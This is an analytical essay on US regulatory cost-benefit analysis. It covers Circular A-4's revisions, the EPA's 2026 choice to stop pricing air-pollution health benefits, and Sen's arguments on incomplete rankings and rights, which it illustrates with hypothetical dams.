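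That assumes the review improves regulations, which many on the left dispute. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, quotes its co-founder complaining that OIRA held up 38 regulations for more than a year while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran it under President Obama. OIRA also works for the president. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that presidents almost always got their way when an analysis went against what they wanted.

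### What Circular A-4 fixes in advance

Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, is meant to prevent agencies from getting conflicting results by using different methods, as the river agencies did in the 1940s. It covers how to define the baseline, which alternatives to compare, which discount rates to apply, whose gains and losses to count and how to report uncertainty. It leaves each agency to choose its own value of a statistical life.

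The circular is also less mechanical than its reputation suggests. Both the 2003 and 2023 versions state that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula" and call for "competent professional judgment". Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, calls this one of the most important sentences in either text, and adds that agencies often ignore several of the circular's requirements. Graham and Noe cite a survey of 106 major regulations from 2010 to 2013 in which only two had fully quantified costs and benefits.

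The table applies each official discount rate to the invented dam from the first section and to a $1 billion benefit that arrives in 100 years. Circular A-4 governs regulations rather than dams, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Official rate | When it applied to regulations | Net value of the dam, $ million | Value today of $1 billion in 100 years, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Until the George H. W. Bush administration | −6.9 | 0.07 |
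| 7% | From then on; alongside 3% from 2003 to 2023 and since 2025 | 28.9 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 2003 to 2023 and since 2025 | 115.2 | 52.0 |
| 2% | Under the 2023 circular | 148.8 | 138.0 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% makes the dam look five times as valuable and the distant benefit 120 times as valuable. The choice of rate therefore matters most for climate rules and other rules that mainly protect later generations. Graham and Noe explain that OIRA asked for two rates in 2003 because economists could not agree on one.

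The 2023 circular also let agencies use a rate that declines over time. One argument for this starts from uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose 1% and 3% are equally likely to be correct, and the analyst averages the present values at the two rates. For a benefit ten years away, the average equals the present value at a single rate of 1.95%. For a benefit 100 years away, the equivalent single rate falls to 1.57%, because the present value at 3% is so small that most of the average comes from the present value at 1%.

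Under the 2003 text, agencies were to report effects abroad separately. Under the 2023 text, they could in some cases include effects on foreigners living abroad in the main result. They then had to add a separate estimate for US citizens and residents, but only if they could produce a reasonably accurate one. For example, a power-plant rule might cost $3 billion and prevent $10 billion of climate damage, of which $1 billion would fall on Americans. Its benefits would exceed its costs only if the analysis counted the damage prevented abroad.

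The two versions also differ on catastrophic risks. The usual practice was to value a risk at its expected loss, as if people were indifferent between a certain loss of $450 and a 1% chance of losing $45,000. The 2023 draft dropped that presumption and asked analysts to allow for people's dislike of large losses. If money matters more to people the less they have, at the rate the 2023 circular assumed elsewhere, someone with $50,000 a year would give up about $1,800 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45,000 of it, which is four times the expected loss. Neither method works when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. An agency can then describe the danger in words or use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the catastrophe must be for the rule to be worth its cost.

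The fourth change concerned distributional weights, multipliers that count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Agencies had been free to describe who gained and who lost, but seldom did. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2023), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the new text suggested weights that in effect count a dollar about 2.6 times as much for someone with half the income. Agencies still had to publish the unweighted figures.

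### What the reviewers advised

The budget office published a draft in April 2023 and received 4,492 comments. Robinson cites a count that found only 185 of them both unique and substantive. The office also asked nine outside experts to review the draft. In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, Blomquist (2025) compares their answers and concludes that the office ignored a consensus. Blomquist was one of the nine and chose the quotations, but they are long enough for readers to check the conclusion.

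It holds best for distributional weights. Eight of the nine wanted the conventional, unweighted calculation to remain the main one, and the ninth, Christina Romer, did not say. Several thought the research on weights was too immature. Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi pointed out that agencies already apply one value of a statistical life to rich and poor alike, which favours the poor even without weights. Most of those who commented on effects abroad wanted the main result to cover only Americans. Kenneth Gillingham disagreed, because a purely domestic figure for a global problem leaves out how other countries respond to US actions.

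The consensus on the discount rate is weaker than Blomquist suggests. The draft proposed a single rate of 1.7%, derived from the yields on government bonds. Hardly anyone liked such an exact figure, and Cary Coglianese said it would convey "a false sense of precision and certainty". Most wanted agencies to show results at more than one rate. Blomquist sees near agreement on about 3%, but Gillingham and Viscusi suggested 2%, and Romer suggested a rate between 2% and 3%. The final circular adopted 2%, so the office did listen about the level, but it kept a single rate.

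In the 2023 review, Blomquist had also warned that weights would push agency analysts towards "team playing". Blomquist thought cost-benefit analysis had survived so many changes of administration because analysts were scientifically objective.

### The return to the 2003 text

The 2023 circular applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to most final ones from 1 January 2025. Later that month the incoming Trump administration withdrew it and restored the 2003 text. President Trump also cancelled a Biden order that had raised the threshold for a full analysis from $100 million to $200 million.

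The withdrawal left out a companion circular, A-94, which the budget office had revised along similar lines in 2023. A-94 covers federal spending rather than regulation, and nobody had rescinded it when Robinson wrote in 2025. Robinson suspects that regulations meet more opposition because they impose direct costs on companies, while the cost of federal spending is harder to see.

In October 2025 OIRA went further with memorandum M-25-36 on deregulation. It cut the time for reviewing a deregulatory action from 90 days to 28, or to 14 where the agency considers the existing regulation plainly unlawful. It also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as an increase in "the scope of private freedom". But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* notes that the memorandum also tells agencies not to "eschew quantification when quantification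 is possible". Three months later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped a kind of quantification it had done for decades.

### The air-pollution decision of January 2026

Fine particles, known as PM2.5 or soot, are 2.5 micrometres across or smaller and can pass through the lungs into the blood. Ozone is a main ingredient of smog. To value a cut in either, the EPA's analysts estimated how much a regulation would reduce emissions and modelled how far pollution would fall in each place. They then used studies of pollution and health to predict how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and multiplied the number of avoided deaths by the value of a statistical life. Deaths avoided by cutting these two pollutants have accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades, according to Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) in *How the US Environmental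 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the research institute Resources for the Future.

The best-known recent estimate is for the EPA's 2024 tightening of the national limit on soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The agency predicted that in 2032 the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays. It put the net benefits that year at up to $46 billion, with as much as $77 of benefit for each dollar spent, which implies a cost of about $600 million.

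In January 2026 the EPA issued a regulation on emissions from gas turbines used in power stations and other large industrial sites. In the accompanying analysis, it estimated the cost of compliance in dollars but not the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone. The agency wrote that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that pollution has fallen and the remaining effects are less certain. It said it would keep counting tons of emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to value their effects. A spokesperson told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that not monetizing an effect does not mean ignoring it.

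The turbine rule itself is minor. The EPA expects it to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, and the benefit of so small a cut would probably have been modest under any method. Critics are concerned about the precedent, and about the stricter limits that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA under Biden, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that a rollback of pollution rules "looks good only because you ignore the main consequence".

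Hubbell and Krupnick answer each of the EPA's reasons. The agency says it used to publish single figures where it should have given ranges. They reply that it has published ranges for decades, tested how the results change under different assumptions, and had its methods approved by several panels of outside scientists. The EPA also doubts that cleaning air that already meets the national limit does any good. Hubbell and Krupnick say the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between pollution and harm, with no safe threshold, and that some studies find each extra microgram does more harm at low levels than at high ones. Hubbell has a stake in the reputation of the agency's software for these calculations because he led the EPA team that built it, but the outside reviews are public.

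Their strongest point is that compliance costs are uncertain too, since nobody can predict what cheaper methods engineers will find. The turbine analysis spends six lines on this, acknowledges that the costs "may be overestimates", and reports them in dollars anyway. If uncertainty is a reason to leave out the benefits, it is hard to see why it isn't also a reason to leave out the costs.

False precision is a fault, and the press releases invited that criticism by leading with the highest numbers. But the peer reviewers had made the same complaint about the 1.7% discount rate, and they recommended showing several rates. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, similarly suggested to Hirji that the agency publish a range. A range would often have been enough to show whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs. If the true benefits of the soot limit were only a tenth of the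 agency's top estimate, they would still be nearly eight times the cost.

### The legal defence and the courts

The best defence of the decision, offered by the law firm Arnold & Porter, is that the Clean Air Act never required these figures. The Act requires the EPA to set national limits that protect public health with a margin of safety, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it does so. For new turbines, the EPA must base limits on the best technology that industry has shown to work, taking its cost into account. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that this does not require the agency to weigh costs against quantified benefits. The requirement for dollar figures comes from the executive orders, which by their own terms cannot be enforced in court.

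The EPA could therefore lawfully set the turbine limits without pricing lives, but that does not make it right to have stopped pricing them, because the executive order of 1993 still requires the analysis. Under the 2003 circular, which this administration chose to restore, agencies should report benefits and costs in a way that reflects "the full probability distribution of potential consequences". The EPA has departed from its own government's guidance, whether or not a court would intervene.

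The 2024 soot limit supports the lawyers' distinction. In November 2025 the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to strike the limit down, arguing that the previous administration had skipped steps Congress required. On 26 June 2026 the court refused and also rejected challenges from Republican-led states and business groups, according to King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, and Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that in July another federal court ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the limit. The law did not allow the agency to rely on the $46 billion, so the limit's survival did not depend on that figure.

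Separate lawsuits challenge the turbine rule. In March 2026, six health and environmental groups asked the same appeals court to review it, and the oil and gas industry is also challenging it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The groups object to the missing health figures and to the limits, which they call unlawfully weak.

### Whether a changing standard can earn trust

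For twenty years Circular A-4 came fairly close to the kind of fixed rule that Porter says substitutes for trust in officials. The same text remained in force under four presidents from both parties, although the first Trump administration worked around it. A 2017 order required agencies to repeal two regulations for each new one and to stay within a cost budget that did not count benefits.

The events since 2023 fit Porter's thesis less well. Shapiro observes that the Biden revisions generally made analyses more favourable to regulation. Serious economists supported each change, but someone who dislikes regulation could reasonably suspect that the administration had chosen the rules for their results. Supporters of regulation can suspect the same of the return to the old text and of the EPA's decision. A rule constrains an official only if the official cannot easily rewrite it, and a president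 can replace a circular within days of taking office. The Army engineers had less freedom, because Congress had written their test into a statute and their rivals could hold them to it.

Even so, the published standard has been useful to critics of officials' decisions. A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation used Circular A-4's rule against double counting to criticize OIRA's 2025 memorandum, since the estimated cost of a regulation may already include the freedom that deregulation restores. Hubbell and Krupnick quote the restored circular in criticizing the EPA. Blomquist could show where the budget office had departed from its reviewers' advice because the office had published that advice. The EPA felt obliged to give a reason for dropping the health figures, and within days former officials were explaining what was wrong with that reason.

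None of these objections has changed the policy, and they come from people who know where to look in long technical documents. The loss of the figures matters more for everyone else, because a cost in dollars cannot be subtracted from a benefit in tons. Outsiders can still estimate the missing benefits, since the EPA's software is free and open to inspection, but their results will not be official EPA figures.

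### Proposals for reform in 2026

Some critics want cost-benefit analysis to cover less. In October 2026, Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* proposed exempting rules about taxes and benefit programmes such as Social Security, which make up roughly half of the major rules that OIRA reviews. Because transfers cancel out in a standard analysis, a rule meant to raise revenue or help the poor shows only its administrative costs. Leiserson's example is a Treasury campaign against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which officials expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of it, the only economic effect in its analysis was a $163 million saving in paperwork. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the $100 billion covers the whole campaign, but the analysis left out the revenue the rule was meant to raise. Distributional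 weights would have solved part of the problem, because a transfer from rich to poor does not cancel out when they are applied.

Graham and Noe want more and better analysis. They expect some of the Biden changes to return in modified form, and they think future administrations will ask for several discount rates, though perhaps not 3% and 7%. The Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group, regards cost-benefit analysis itself as biased towards business and wants to overhaul OIRA. Shapiro doubts that the executive branch can still be relied on for analysis, because now that one side has told agencies to disregard inconvenient analysis, a president who favours regulation has little reason to demand it either. Shapiro concludes that the practice will have to survive outside the executive branch.

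The courts could set the standard. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Graham and Noe think agencies that skip cost-benefit analysis will increasingly lose in court. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, is more cautious. He says in a news item from the law firm Bracewell (2026) that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits, but that the courts have "not waded into the question of how exactly" the EPA should do it.

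## Sen on explicit reasons and incomplete rankings

Sen argued in 2000 that a cost-benefit analysis can include uncertain values as ranges, as long as the analyst does not insist on a complete ranking of the options. His argument would apply to the health figures the EPA dropped in 2026.

Sen criticises cost-benefit analysis as a practitioner. In 1972 he, Partha Dasgupta and Stephen Marglin wrote guidelines on project evaluation for the United Nations. In his 2000 paper, he asks that the method's defenders include people who accept its basic idea but are unhappy with how analysts usually apply it. His main complaint is that the usual procedure bundles together requirements that people could accept or reject separately. He sorts twelve of these requirements into four layers.

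| Layer | What it asks of the analyst |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles | State the values openly; judge by consequences; add up benefits and subtract costs |
| Structural demands | Rank every pair of options; know the outcomes or their probabilities; fix the weights in advance |
| Evaluative indifferences | Give no value of their own to actions, motives, rights or freedom; ignore changes in people's values |
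| Market-centred valuation | Rely on willingness to pay; treat possible compensation as enough; do without social choice |

Each layer makes the method easier to use but reduces its support. Sen thinks someone who accepts only the foundational principles is still doing cost-benefit analysis, and he calls the claim that the full set is the only version "quite arbitrary".

### The three foundational principles

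Explicit valuation means giving the reasons and the weights behind a recommendation. It conflicts with the traditional view that a person can know what is right without knowing why. Sen wouldn't ask for it in private life, where explaining everyday decisions would take too long and sound as pompous as a wine expert's commentary. Governments have more to explain, because people who had no part in a decision may legitimately ask why officials chose one project over another.

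Sen has a doubt about explicitness even for governments, which he takes from Sunstein's work on "incompletely theorized agreements", where people agree on what to do but not on why. A farmer and a conservationist might both support a small dam for incompatible reasons, and their alliance could break up if they had to write a joint justification. Sen still favours explicitness, because it lets people consent knowingly and makes it harder to push through decisions that most would reject if they saw the reasons. He adds that the parties don't need a shared set of weights. Each can rank the options separately, and they can then act on the comparisons that are the same in every ranking.

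Broadly consequential evaluation means judging a decision by its results, and Sen allows a violated right to count as one of them. People who think that duty settles the matter whatever follows would still reject the principle. Sen's examples are Gandhi, who insisted on non-violence regardless of the consequences, and Krishna, who tells the warrior Arjuna in the Bhagavad Gita that he must fight in a just war, although many people on both sides will die. A villager who believes that the state may never evict a family by force, however many lives a dam would save, would reject cost-benefit analysis because it relies on this principle. Sen thinks the principle makes good sense but expects such people to go on disagreeing.

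Additive accounting means weighting each kind of benefit, adding the results and subtracting the costs, which Sen treats as forgone benefits. Addition is an assumption, though one so familiar that it is easy to overlook. The mathematician John Nash, for example, used multiplication instead in his work on bargaining. Plain addition applies the same weight to the first unit of a good and the last, whereas people usually value each extra unit less as they get more of it. This hardly matters for a small change, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, but many public projects make large changes.

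Suppose a dam displaces 500 people from a valley and costs them $30,000 each, because the school, the market and most of the neighbours remain. A dam that displaces 2,000 might destroy the whole community, so that each of the other 1,500 loses $60,000. The total loss is $105 million, compared with $60 million at a constant $30,000 per person. Sen says that for projects of this size, analysts have to work out the quantities and the weights together.

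### What the structural demands add

A complete ranking requires an exact weight for every effect, so that the analyst can compare any two options. Critics have called such exact weights implausible, and Sen largely agrees. But he denies that reasoning from consequences requires them, so the criticism applies to the usual practice of cost-benefit analysis and not to the method itself.

The usual practice also assumes that the analyst knows each option's outcome, or at least how probable each possible outcome is. Sen accepts that expected values, such as the dam's 0.2 deaths prevented a year, often work well enough. But someone still has to justify the probabilities, and the rule for combining them rests on demanding assumptions. Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis, concedes in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies sometimes have only wide ranges for outcomes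 and probabilities. In rarer cases, they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sen would handle uncertain facts the same way as uncertain values, by carrying the whole range through the calculation.

Finally, analysts normally fix the weights before calculating. Sen objects that many value judgements rest on factual assumptions, often unstated. An official who prices displacement at $10,000 a person is assuming something about how the families will live afterwards, and might change the figure after learning more or seeing which dam it favours. Sen therefore suggests iterative valuation, in which the analyst starts with tentative weights, works out the ranking they produce, and then asks whether the weights still seem right. People sometimes have clearer views about a whole outcome than about the price of one part of it, so an analyst can reasonably revise a weight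 after seeing the ranking.

Richardson (2000) draws a harsher conclusion in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard*, published in the same journal issue as Sen's paper. He argues that intelligent deliberation requires a willingness to reshape one's aims as new information comes in, and that cost-benefit analysis therefore can't serve as a general standard for public choice. Sen thinks the method allows such revision, though analysts seldom make use of it. The risk is that officials who can change the weights after seeing the result can keep changing them until the analysis supports the dam they favour. Publishing every round of the analysis would at least let outsiders see this happening.

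### Maximal options and best ones

An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better than it. The two are the same when the ranking is complete, but if some pairs of options can't be compared, there may be several maximal options and no best one. Sen argues that a rational chooser needs only a maximal option.

He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. In the popular version, the donkey is indifferent between them. Sen finds that version less interesting, because if the haystacks are equally good, each is a best choice and the donkey can eat either. In his version, the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, and it starves because it insists on finding the best one. Eating from either would have made sense, since either was better than starving.

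### The dam with a range of weights

Suppose a government has four options. People disagree about how much displacement costs those who have to move, but everyone accepts that it is between $10,000 and $80,000 a person. Let w be the weight in millions of dollars per thousand people displaced, so w is between 10 and 80. For simplicity, w doesn't depend on how many people have to move. One option is the large dam from the first section, worth $135 million at a 3% discount rate before subtracting the cost of displacement.

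| Option | People displaced | Score, $ million | w = 10 | w = 50 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 2,000 | 135 − 2w | 115 | 35 | −25 |
| Small dam | 500 | 70 − 0.5w | 65 | 45 | 30 |
| Badly sited dam | 1,500 | 60 − 1.5w | 45 | −15 | −60 |
| No dam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One option ranks above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Each score changes in a straight line as w rises, so we only need to check the two ends. The small dam beats the badly sited dam by 10 + w, which is 20 at the low end and 90 at the high end. It also beats having no dam, by 65 at the low end and 30 at the high end. This rules out both the badly sited dam and having no dam. A farmer who thinks w is 10 and a campaigner who thinks it is 80 can agree to reject those two options even if they agree on nothing else.

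The large dam's lead over the small one is 65 − 1.5w, which is 50 when w is 10 and −55 when w is 80. Because the lead changes sign, the two dams are unranked. Both are maximal, since no other option beats either of them. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that doesn't order every pair.

That is different from being indifferent between the two dams. If the government were indifferent, saving $1 million on the large dam would make it the better choice. Here the saving only moves the weight at which the two dams tie from 43.3 to 44, and people who disagreed before will still disagree.

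A narrower range of weights can settle the choice. Suppose everyone accepts, after a study of earlier resettlements, that the loss is at least $50,000 a person. With w between 50 and 80, the small dam beats the large one by 10 when w is 50 and by 55 when w is 80. The small dam is then the only maximal option, and also the best one, although nobody has agreed on an exact weight. A range of 10 to 40 would have left only the large dam as maximal, and a range of 30 to 60 would have left both.

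Uncertainty about the facts can leave the choice unsettled again. With the range from 10 to 40, suppose the large dam might overrun its construction budget by up to 27%, the median for past dams, while the small dam's cost is certain. At a weight of 40, the large dam could then score as little as 28, against 50 for the small one, so both are maximal again.

Sen's test is permissive. It would admit a medium dam that displaces 1,200 people and scores 95 − 1.2w, even though that dam never comes first. The large dam beats it at any weight below 50 and the small dam beats it at any weight above 36, but no single dam beats it across the whole range, so it counts as maximal. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, as Jitendranath (2024) explains in *Optimization and Beyond*. Levi would allow only options that come first on at least one acceptable valuation, which excludes the medium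 dam. Whether that is an improvement is debatable, because a cautious government might well prefer the medium dam. It is never more than $32 million worse than the best choice, while the large dam can be $55 million worse and the small one $50 million worse.

Jitendranath also argues that an option's being maximal does not justify choosing it. The example is Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard tells a mother that she must choose which one of her two children will live. She cannot rank the two outcomes, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies that she has a rationally justified choice, which Jitendranath finds hard to believe.

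The objection also has a formal version. Out of any two options, at least one must be maximal, since they can't each be worse than the other. So if a justified choice needs only a maximal option, no choice between two options is ever hard. Jitendranath adds the principle that if a choice is not hard, and choosing between the option picked and a new one is not hard either, then adding the new option doesn't make the choice hard. Since larger sets of options can be built up from two by adding one at a time, it follows that there are no hard choices.

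The objection does limit what an official can claim. A minister who builds the large dam because no other option is better has given the families no reason to prefer it to the small one. But the badly sited dam is still a mistake, and the minister still has to choose between the other two.

### What a forced ranking leaves out

An analyst who has to rank the two dams using the original range must choose a single weight. The midpoint between 10 and 80 is 45, which puts the small dam ahead by $2.5 million. An analyst who thinks in ratios could just as reasonably use the geometric mean, about 28, which puts the large dam ahead by $23 million. Leaving displacement out because nobody can measure it properly is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which puts the large dam ahead by $65 million.

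Sen worries most about omission. He blames the neglect of human costs partly on a "despotic quest for complete orderings", which leads analysts to ignore whatever they measure least exactly or agree on least. He argues that a range of values may settle a decision even when nobody can defend any single figure in it. If w is between 50 and 80, the small dam is better at every acceptable weight, but an analyst who leaves the cost out will recommend the large one.

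The survey of 106 major US rules that Graham and Noe cite comes from Masur and Posner's *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016). Agencies quantified no benefits for 47 of these rules and no costs for 20. The gap fits Sen's charge, since the cost of new equipment, for example, is usually easier to estimate than the benefit of better health. More recently, the White House budget office found that 11 of 30 major rules it reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. That count excludes rules that mainly transfer money.

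To see how much the missing items mattered, Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses that the EPA prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. Sinden chose the EPA because people usually regard its analyses as the best. In 80% of them, the EPA left out benefits for lack of data while describing them as important, significant or substantial, or as potentially so. For example, an analysis of arsenic in drinking water put no figure on five of the seven cancers linked to arsenic. The 80% figure doesn't show how large the missing benefits were, and an agency that wants to defend a rule has a reason to call them important.

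The clearest case is the EPA's limit on mercury from power stations, which cost $9.6 billion. The only mercury-related benefit the agency counted was preventing IQ loss in children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It included only fish caught for recreation in US waters, not fish bought in shops, and valued the benefit at about $5 million. The EPA described other harms at length, including memory loss and damage to the heart and immune system, but put no dollar figures on them. When the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in 2015, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not even rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

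The mercury case supports Sen on the effect of leaving things out more than on the cause. The EPA lacked data and openly admitted the gaps, but readers treated the incomplete total as complete. Even a wide range for the other harms would have made that harder.

Omissions can also matter when a rule easily passes a cost-benefit test. The EPA estimated that its plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations would have net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030, without counting several kinds of health and environmental gain. Masur and Posner point out that counting all the gains might have justified a stricter plan.

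Some economists have defended counting unmeasured benefits as zero. Robert Hahn did so in a study of 136 regulations, including a waste incinerator rule for which the EPA couldn't value cuts in lead, mercury, cadmium and dioxin. Hahn argued that the practice encourages agencies to find numbers, that any other figure would be arbitrary, and that officials can still consider unmeasured effects alongside the total. Masur and Posner reply that encouragement is useless when the information doesn't exist or costs too much to collect. They also argue that zero is harder to justify than an honest guess, which seems right, since nobody thinks cutting lead emissions is worth nothing.

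### Whether an open ranking gives officials too much freedom

A defender of the usual method can object that a ranking with two dams left at the top is unfinished, because the government can build at most one and officials will choose between them for their own reasons.

Sen (1997) accepts, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. But a deadline adds no information about w, so if the minister must sign by Friday, the dams will be as hard to rank then as they were on Monday. An analyst who ranks them anyway has made up part of the answer. Sen was still defending incomplete rankings in *The importance of incompleteness* (2018).

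The worry about discretion is more serious. A minister who is allowed to choose either of two dams can pick the large one to please the farmers. Masur and Posner suspect that regulators are tempted to call benefits unquantifiable even when they could estimate them, because a published estimate gives opponents something to attack. Sinden describes a case from 2017, when the Trump administration wanted to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. The EPA declared that benefits it had previously quantified were unquantifiable. This cut the estimated total by 85% to 90%, so the monetised benefits no longer exceeded the costs.

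In the wetlands case, though, officials gained discretion by dropping an uncertain figure. If the EPA had been required to keep those benefits in the analysis as a range, it would have had to explain why the range should not include its own earlier estimate. A forced ranking also leaves discretion to the analyst, who decides which dam ranks higher by picking a weight of 28 or 45, and the public may see only the total.

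Ranges also have a weakness, because someone has to set the ends and Sen gives no rule for choosing them. People who want the large dam will argue that w cannot exceed 40, and those who want the small one will argue that it cannot be below 50. An analyst afraid of excluding anyone's view might let w run to 200, but then having no dam becomes maximal again, because even the small dam scores below zero once w passes 140.

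Sunstein (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review*, argues that where the law lets an agency consider costs and benefits, the agency needs a non-arbitrary justification for failing to quantify them. Courts could also require agencies to justify the upper and lower ends of a range in this way.

Masur and Posner would go further and have agencies use their staff's experience to make an explicit guess at every missing figure. Agencies would have to plan in advance how to check each guess, revise it as evidence came in, and use the same figures as other agencies. Unlike leaving a figure permanently blank, this restores a complete ranking and makes it possible to correct mistakes.

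The proposal works best where the uncertainty is about facts. If the government builds the small dam, it can follow the 500 displaced people for ten years and learn what happened to their incomes and health. It would learn much less about how to value a village that no longer exists, and reasonable people may still disagree widely about that. The government can still publish the break-even figure on which its choice depends, about $43,300 a person.

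## Sen on rights, freedoms and changing values

The break-even figure of $43,300 a person puts a price on what displaced people lose, but leaves out how the government moved them. Suppose two families each lose a house to the small dam and receive $150,000. Officials visited the first family a year ahead, explained the plan, listened to objections and let the family choose where to go. Police arrived at the second family's door one morning with a lorry and a cheque. If the families end up with identical houses and incomes, a standard analysis records the same loss for both.

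Sen finds three kinds of "evaluative indifference" in standard cost-benefit analysis. Analysts do not value actions, motives or rights in themselves. They value freedom only for what people get by using it. They use people's values to predict behaviour, but do not ask how to judge a project that changes those values.

### The result and how it came about

Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is the final state of affairs, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it and the freedoms people exercised. The two families have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

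Sen gives the example of fasting. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If the food is taken away, the person who was fasting can no longer choose to go hungry, and so has lost something despite never intending to eat the food.

The standard method misses this loss because it values a set of options by the one people choose. Suppose a displaced family can have either cash or farmland and prefers the cash. With V for the value of a set of options and u for the value of a single option:

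V({cash, land}) = max(u(cash), u(land)) = u(cash) = V({cash})

The offer of land therefore adds nothing. Economists do value unused options when people are unsure what they will want later, but this family is sure. Sen would allow the larger set of options to be worth more, which means valuing people's opportunities as well as what they choose. He thinks neglecting freedom is as serious as neglecting rights, since many rights are claims on other people to respect someone's freedom or help secure it. He says motives matter too, though less in public decisions than in personal ones.

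Counting the process can change a recommendation. Suppose the small dam is worth $55 million after the analyst subtracts a loss of $30,000 for each of the 500 people displaced. Consulting them would cost $400,000 and delay the whole project by a year, which at a 3% discount rate would reduce its present value by another $1.6 million. If consultation changes nothing else, a standard analysis would support evicting them without a hearing, which saves $2 million, or $4,000 per person displaced. An analyst who looks at comprehensive outcomes would ask whether the wrong of evicting people unheard should count for more than that. Many people would say it should, even if they couldn't put a price on being heard.

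Economists could point out that the standard method can, in principle, already count the value of being heard, because the families would pay something for it. But analysts prefer to infer values from markets, and there is no market for hearings. Sen answers that such concerns still matter when people have no opportunity to express them through the method.

### Rights violations as consequences

Many political theorists have assumed that anyone who judges decisions by their results has to leave rights out. Sen thinks this assumption comes from a narrow idea of results, inherited from utilitarians, who concentrate on happiness or satisfied desires. He considers it obvious that if a government jails dissidents, one result is a violation of their rights.

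Sen gives the example of the Emergency in India in the mid-1970s, when the government suspended civil liberties. People can sensibly say that 1976 was a very bad year for civil rights because of the government's policies. The voters who then removed that government were judging it by its consequences, including the violation of rights.

Scholars disagree about whether this still counts as consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter in judging an act. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, notes that the economist Kotaro Suzumura classed Sen's approach as consequentialist in 2000 and as non-consequentialist in later work. Qizilbash argues that the answer depends on whether "outcome" means the culmination outcome or the comprehensive one. Sen, in another paper from 2000, called the question of the name "rather uninteresting".

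### Whether a right can be weighed at all

Deontologists, who hold that some duties bind whatever the consequences, object that a right limits what a government may do in pursuit of benefits. Once an analyst enters the right as a cost, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Even if the analyst charges $1 million for each of the 500 people evicted without a hearing, a dam with more than $500 million of other net benefits still passes. Scanlon agrees with Sen on many topics, but in *Sen and Consequentialism* (2001) he singles out consequentialism as an area where they differ.

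Counting violations also seems to allow an official to commit one to prevent others. Suppose a mob will drive two families from their homes unless an official evicts a third, and all three evictions would violate the same right. If the official only counts violations, evicting the third family is better, because it results in one violation instead of two. Someone who sees the right as a limit on what officials may do would say the official must not evict them.

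Sen responds by letting the value of an outcome depend on who is choosing. In the Bhagavad Gita, part of Arjuna's reason for not wanting to fight is that he would have to do much of the killing himself. Similarly, the official could regard evicting one family as worse than failing to stop a mob from evicting two. The official would still be judging by consequences, but would reach the deontologist's verdict. Regan (1983) rejects this approach in *Against Evaluator Relativity*. Whatever its merits for individuals, the approach fits awkwardly into a government report that is supposed to give everyone the same ranking. A government could at most adopt a rule that violations by its own officials count for more than violations by others.

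Giving rights infinite weight doesn't solve the problem either, because one eviction would then be as bad as a thousand, and a one-in-a-million chance of an eviction would be as bad as a certain one. It makes more sense to treat the right as a constraint, by discarding every option that violates it and then choosing the one with the largest net benefit from the rest. In the example, this rules out evicting people without hearing them, and respecting the right costs $2 million.

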